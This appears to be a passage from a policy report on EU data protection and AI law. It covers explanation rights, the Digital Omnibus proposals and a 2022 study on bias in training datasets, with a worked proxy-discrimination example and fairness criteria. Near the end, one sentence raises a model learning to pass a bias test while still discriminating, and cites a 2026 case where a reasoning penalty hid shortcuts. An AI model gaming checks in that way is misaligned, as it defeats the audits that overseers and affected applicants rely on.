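This right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so a lender can still avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap by covering decisions that a person or organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. People can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety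 or fundamental rights. This right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, and under the Act as adopted it applies from 2 August 2026.

Sartor and Lagioia warned against expecting too much from a right to an explanation. They compared it with consent, which protects people poorly because most lack the time and knowledge to use it well. Most people who receive an explanation would not know which standards to measure it against, and those who find a flaw may still not get a better decision. The study gives no figures on how many people would ask for one. The Austrian case shows that one persistent customer can win a ruling that benefits everyone. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have also used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. But drivers on one platform can compare what they receive, which rejected loan applicants can rarely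 do because few of them know one another.

### Guidance instead of new law

This is why one of the study's main recommendations is collective enforcement, which would let groups of people seek injunctions and compensation together. The study points to a draft directive on consumer redress, which the EU adopted in late 2020 with the GDPR among the laws it covers. Its other main recommendations are to leave the GDPR without major changes and to have data protection authorities, above all the European Data Protection Board, publish guidance with realistic examples. It also suggests that controllers notify authorities of new profiling applications and be able to ask for a non-binding opinion in advance.

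Wallace and Castro (2018), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* that the GDPR would put European firms at a disadvantage against competitors in North America and Asia. They argued that human review would raise labour costs, that having to explain decisions would push firms towards simpler and less accurate models, and that fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover would deter small companies. They recommended amending the law to abolish the right to human review and to let firms reuse data without fresh consent unless this posed a significant risk.

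Sartor and Lagioia respond to the general claim that AI is incompatible with the GDPR, which they attribute to other scholars without mentioning Wallace and Castro's think tank. Their response is strong on the reuse of data. Wallace and Castro wrote that firms need each person's permission before doing anything new with the data, but the GDPR allows reuse for compatible purposes without it. The response is much weaker on cost, and Sartor and Lagioia say that heavy fines combined with vague rules may keep small companies out of new ventures.

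Neither side's evidence establishes how much the GDPR costs European AI firms. Wallace and Castro published two months before the regulation applied, so they could only forecast its effects. They cite an estimate that AI could add $2.5 trillion to Europe's economy by 2030, but that figure does not measure how much the GDPR would reduce the gain. The study shows that there are lawful ways to use AI under the GDPR but has no data on what firms pay to comply. Measuring the cost would require comparing firms subject to the regulation with similar firms that are not.

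The two sides also differ over whether to trust the authorities. Wallace and Castro complained that the Working Party preferred restrictive readings. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly accuses the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, of deliberately leaving questions about AI unresolved. The Board's opinion on AI models came four and a half years after the study asked for guidance, and it leaves much to case-by-case assessment. This is a poor result for a strategy that depended on guidance, though the courts have answered some of the open questions.

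### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission has since proposed amending the GDPR and other EU data laws through its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One amendment would narrow the definition of personal data, so that some pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR for particular organisations. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed any change to the definition because the definition determines whether the GDPR applies. Another amendment would clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which is close to the study's generous reading.

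The most important proposal for AI is a new Article 88c. According to a note from the Council of the EU, it concerns legitimate interest as a basis for both the "development and operation" of AI systems. It would write the study's interpretation into law for development, but for operation it departs from the study's view that a person's own wishes should take priority once a model is applied to them. The proposal keeps the balancing of interests and adds a right to object, but objecting leaves individuals with a burden that consent would place on the company.

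Member states resisted at first, dropping the changes to the definition and to Article 22 from their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In a second draft, dated 15 April, they explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, a joint draft report by two Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

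The Council's position, agreed on 21 October 2026, is more favourable to AI developers. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, but it also aims to "streamline AI training", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, described it as opening up personal data for training. Governments thus softened the resistance they had shown in April but stayed close to the study's advice on the definition.

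The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the Parliament, and on 17 November Turki described the GDPR changes as still only planned. Until they become law, a bank that trains a credit model has to work from the 2016 GDPR, the Court's rulings and the Board's opinion.

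## Auditing datasets for bias

A bank can obey all of these rules and still train its credit model on records that are biased against some groups. STOA's 2022 study examines how such bias passes from data into decisions and which laws could reduce it.

The study reviews research and law and, despite its title, does not audit a dataset. The Barcelona researchers reviewed published work on bias, most of it from the previous three years, while the lawyers and philosophers analysed EU law, court rulings and several draft laws. They also drew on events in Madrid and Vienna, an online debate and conversations with outside experts. The literature review is described as exhaustive in the methods chapter but as non-exhaustive in the introduction, which is more accurate because many of the examples are well-known cases from the press. Such a review can show that bias arises in many ways, but not how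 often each one occurs.

The study does not cover systems that learn from constantly changing sources such as the internet, so its advice suits a bank's credit model better than it suits today's general-purpose chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of online text.

### How bias enters a system

In statistics, bias is any systematic deviation from a reference value and can be harmless or even useful, but in everyday speech it means prejudice. A company's records may show accurately that it has appointed few women as executives, and a model trained on them may learn to favour men. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues write that developers would have to bias the data deliberately to get fair results from such records.

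The STOA study on dataset auditing sorts bias by when it arises. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the developers. The study gives the example of COMPAS, American software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime and that is biased against Black people. Technical bias comes from how people build a system or gather its data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some countries calculated death rates only from seriously ill patients while others tested more widely, so the figures were not comparable. Emerging bias appears once a system is in use. StreetBump, an app for reporting potholes, attracted users mainly from the wealthiest parts of the city, which put poorer residents at a disadvantage.

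Bias can enter at every stage of development. The study discusses most remedies separately from these stages, so the table below matches remedies to stages by purpose.

| Stage | How bias enters | Example | Detection and reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Developers build their own assumptions into the goal | Software that recognises only two genders | Mixed teams that include ethicists and people from affected groups |
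| Collecting and preparing data | Some groups are missing, or people label examples wrongly | A breast-cancer model trained on 60,000 mammograms, 95% of them from white women | Checks on how well the data cover each group; better collection |
| Training | The model learns an imbalance or a misleading correlation | Amazon's recruiting tool, which was biased against women | A fairness requirement built into the training |
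| Testing | Developers accept results they expected or overlook biased ones | Commercial face-analysis systems that did particularly badly on dark-skinned women | Separate error rates for each group; outside audits |
| Use | The population changes, or users teach the system bad habits | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to make racist remarks in less than a day | Regular monitoring; fresh data |

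### Why deleting group labels is not enough

Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data often fails to remove bias because other details act as proxies, permitted pieces of data that stand in for a protected trait. According to the study, the neighbourhood, education and sports listed in an applicant's CV can all reveal gender or race.

An example invented for this report shows how much a single proxy can reveal. An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 from group A (50%) and 100 of the 400 from group B (25%). It deletes the group labels and trains a model whose only input is where each applicant lives. In this example, 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. Where applicants lived made no difference to hiring within each group.

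The north then has 60 applicants from A, of whom the employer hired 30, and 360 from B, of whom it hired 90, so its overall hiring rate is about 29% (120 out of 420). The south's rate is about 48% (280 out of 580). The model predicts each district's rate for everyone who lives there. Since most of group A lives in the south and most of group B in the north, the average prediction is about 46% for A and 31% for B. Deleting the labels has reduced the gap from 25 points to about 16.

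The gap in actual decisions could grow. If the employer interviews only people with a predicted rate above 40%, it will invite everyone from the south and nobody from the north, which means inviting 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

Deleting the labels also hides the problem, because nobody can calculate the averages for A and B without them. An auditor would see only that applicants from the south do better. Boucher wrote in 2020 that machine-learning tools inevitably learn the biases of the society around them. Removing a label does not undo that learning.

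De Miguel Beriain and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a system's results against sensitive traits before excluding those traits. If the data do not include them, developers can ask people for consent to collect them, run a survey, or infer the traits from other information. Inference relies on the same proxies that can lead a model to discriminate. For example, an auditor can use the district where people live to estimate which group they belong to. But this creates new sensitive data about people, some of it wrong.

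Bias matters as much in lending as in hiring. In a note on algorithmic discrimination, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) warned that credit systems may mask bias based on factors such as clients' residence or ethnicity.

### Measuring and correcting bias

Even with the labels, an auditor has to decide what counts as fair. The study gives three criteria. In the formulas, R is the model's prediction, Y is the actual outcome, G is the person's group, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

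- Independence (R ⊥ G): the model selects the same share of each group.
- Separation (R ⊥ G | Y): among people with the same actual outcome, the model selects the same share of each group, so its error rates are equal.
- Sufficiency (Y ⊥ G | R): among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group has the good outcome.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose a model reproduced the invented employer's past decisions perfectly, selecting 50% of A and 25% of B. It would make no errors when measured against the records, so it would satisfy separation and sufficiency but fail independence. If prejudice caused the original gap, the model would copy that prejudice and still pass two of the three tests, because the records show whom the employer hired, not who would have done the job well. The study rightly warns that no criterion is conclusive on its own.

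Developers can correct bias in a model at three points. Before training, they can transform the data, whatever the model will later be used for. During training, they can include a fairness criterion, though each method for doing this is specific to one kind of model. After training, they can adjust the finished model. This works even on opaque models and requires no retraining, but it is usually less effective.

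De Miguel Beriain and colleagues give several reasons why bias is hard to detect. A model learns facts and stereotypes in the same way. It should learn that obesity raises the risk of colorectal cancer, but not that fat people never exercise, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two. The most troublesome biases are those that nobody intended or expected, because nobody is looking for them. Opaque models and trade secrets, two of the transparency challenges Boucher described, also make detection harder. Finally, an audit may soon be out of date or not apply elsewhere. The same tool may behave differently in Nebraska and in Madrid, and a system for allocating social assistance may need a new check if many refugee women start to apply.

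### Whether AI could become less biased than people

The study's most optimistic claim is that AI recommendations will probably be less biased than human ones at some point, because people can review a machine and correct it consistently. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues argue that racist practices are easier to find and remove in one hiring system than in thousands of recruiters. One of their cases supports this. Outside researchers showed that face-analysis systems from IBM and other companies worked better for some genders and skin tones than for others, and IBM then changed its training data and worked to make its new system more accurate.

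A model can be easier to inspect without being less biased, though. A proper test would give recruiters and a model the same applications, vary only the applicant's apparent group, and compare how much each one's decisions differed between groups. It would repeat the comparison on new applications after developers had corrected the model. It would also need to cover the final decisions, since recruiters may ignore the model's advice or trust it too much. Checking whether the better candidates got the jobs would be harder still, because employers see the work of only the people they hire. The study reports no comparison of this kind.

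Scale is the most serious problem for the claim. A prejudiced recruiter harms applicants at one firm, but another firm's recruiter may judge them differently. If many firms buy the same biased model, the same people are disadvantaged at all of them. According to the study's own conclusions, AI tends to magnify human biases and adds new ones.

Correction can also fail. Amazon's developers knew that their recruiting tool was biased against women and tried to fix it, but the company eventually abandoned the project. This partly supports the study, since a company can switch off a biased model but not a prejudice that its managers share. A model corrected against one bias test might also learn to pass the test while still discriminating in other ways. Google's training accident of 2026, in which a penalty on written reasoning made shortcuts less visible, is only indirect evidence of this danger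 because it did not involve discrimination. The study's claim is a reasonable hope, but the study does not provide the evidence to call it likely.

### Gaps in the law of 2022

EU discrimination law did not prohibit many biased decisions. The directives on goods and services covered only sex and race, so people renting a home or buying insurance were not protected from discrimination by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The Commission proposed a broader directive in 2008, but it never became law. Charging country dwellers more than city dwellers for the same product might seem unfair, but it broke none of these rules.

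De Miguel Beriain and colleagues hoped that the GDPR's principle of fairness would fill the gaps. They reasoned that people were unlikely to accept processing that harmed them and spared others. By that reasoning, every loan refusal would be unfair, since each one harms one person and not another. They conceded that the Court of Justice had never defined fairness in data protection law and that the GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, which can carry the same biases.

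The STOA study on dataset auditing called Article 10, on data quality, probably the most important data clause in the draft AI Act. It also supported the draft's requirement to keep monitoring a high-risk system throughout its life. It criticised the draft for letting providers certify many high-risk systems themselves, and for giving people harmed by a system no means to complain or sue under the Act. The draft Data Act would have standardised descriptions of datasets, including their contents, licences, collection methods and quality. Neither the draft Data Act nor the draft Data Governance Act required certificates for datasets, but the study predicted that a voluntary market in them would develop. More broadly, it criticised the drafts as poorly connected to the GDPR, so a system could comply with the AI Act and still break data protection law.

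### The five options and what became of them

The study's summary refers to four policy options but lists five. The options brief, which the law journal *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano* (2022) reprinted, contains the same five.

| Option in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass no separate law on bias and remove conflicts between existing and planned laws | The AI Act includes rules on bias, and its 2026 amendment reduces some overlap with the GDPR |
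| Prevent bias from data collection onwards | Article 10 requires this for high-risk systems, but does not apply yet |
| Certify datasets for high-risk systems, by law or voluntarily | The AI Act requires no separate certificate for datasets |
| Give people information about the training data behind decisions that affect them | Article 86 of the AI Act offers an explanation of the system's role, not details of its training data |
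| Help companies, especially small ones, to comply | Small firms get simpler paperwork and priority access to supervised test environments |

The second option relies heavily on the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Despite the acronym, these principles have little to do with fairness. A collection of mammograms could meet all four even if almost all of them came from white women.

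Certification is the most developed option. A certificate could confirm that a dataset's maker had used the best available methods against bias, or that it had described the data accurately. The second kind is more realistic, because data that suit one use may not suit another. In the study's example, a dataset of women's records suits a tool for cervical cancer but not one that allocates hospital beds. Outside checks would be more trustworthy than self-certification but also slower and more expensive. One estimate in the study is that a yearly two-day audit by two people would cost about €9,000. García Higuera added that certificates might give "a false impression of safety", since systems and their datasets keep changing.

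Like Article 86, the transparency option covered decisions in which a person acts on a system's advice. Article 85 of the Act also addresses part of the team's complaint about remedies by letting people report suspected breaches to the authorities.

### Article 10 and the Digital Omnibus on AI

Article 10 is the AI Act's main rule on datasets. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes it as a new obligation on providers to check their data against quality criteria, which include examining and correcting bias. The draft quoted in the 2022 study required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. The final text, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, softens this to "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The change is sensible because no large dataset is perfect, but it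 leaves open how much effort is enough. The Article also requires providers to consider the place and setting in which people will use the system, which addresses the study's point about Nebraska and Madrid.

The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The employer in the invented example could therefore use ethnicity data to check hiring software it had bought.

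The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked that such processing remain strictly necessary, and the adopted text sets that standard for everyone.

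Two of these conditions partly conflict with the 2022 study. Withholding the data from other parties makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the check. Deleting the data after a correction means an organisation may have to collect them again for the continuous monitoring that the team wanted. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues had also feared "considerable legal chaos" if the AI Act's impact assessments clashed with those under the GDPR. The omnibus helps here by allowing organisations to reuse relevant parts of a GDPR assessment in the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

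The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 10. For systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so companies may use sensitive data to look for bias well before the Act requires any of them to look for it. Article 4a expressly does not create such a duty for organisations outside the original rule.

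Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. The 2022 study had called these standards a "fundamental pillar" of regulation and noted that work on them had barely begun. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When this timeline was last updated, in October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had come out that month, and the rest were still in development.

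Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus mainly provided more time. She considers the high-risk rules too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real". The postponement also disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. Until December 2027, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, and the study found gaps in both.
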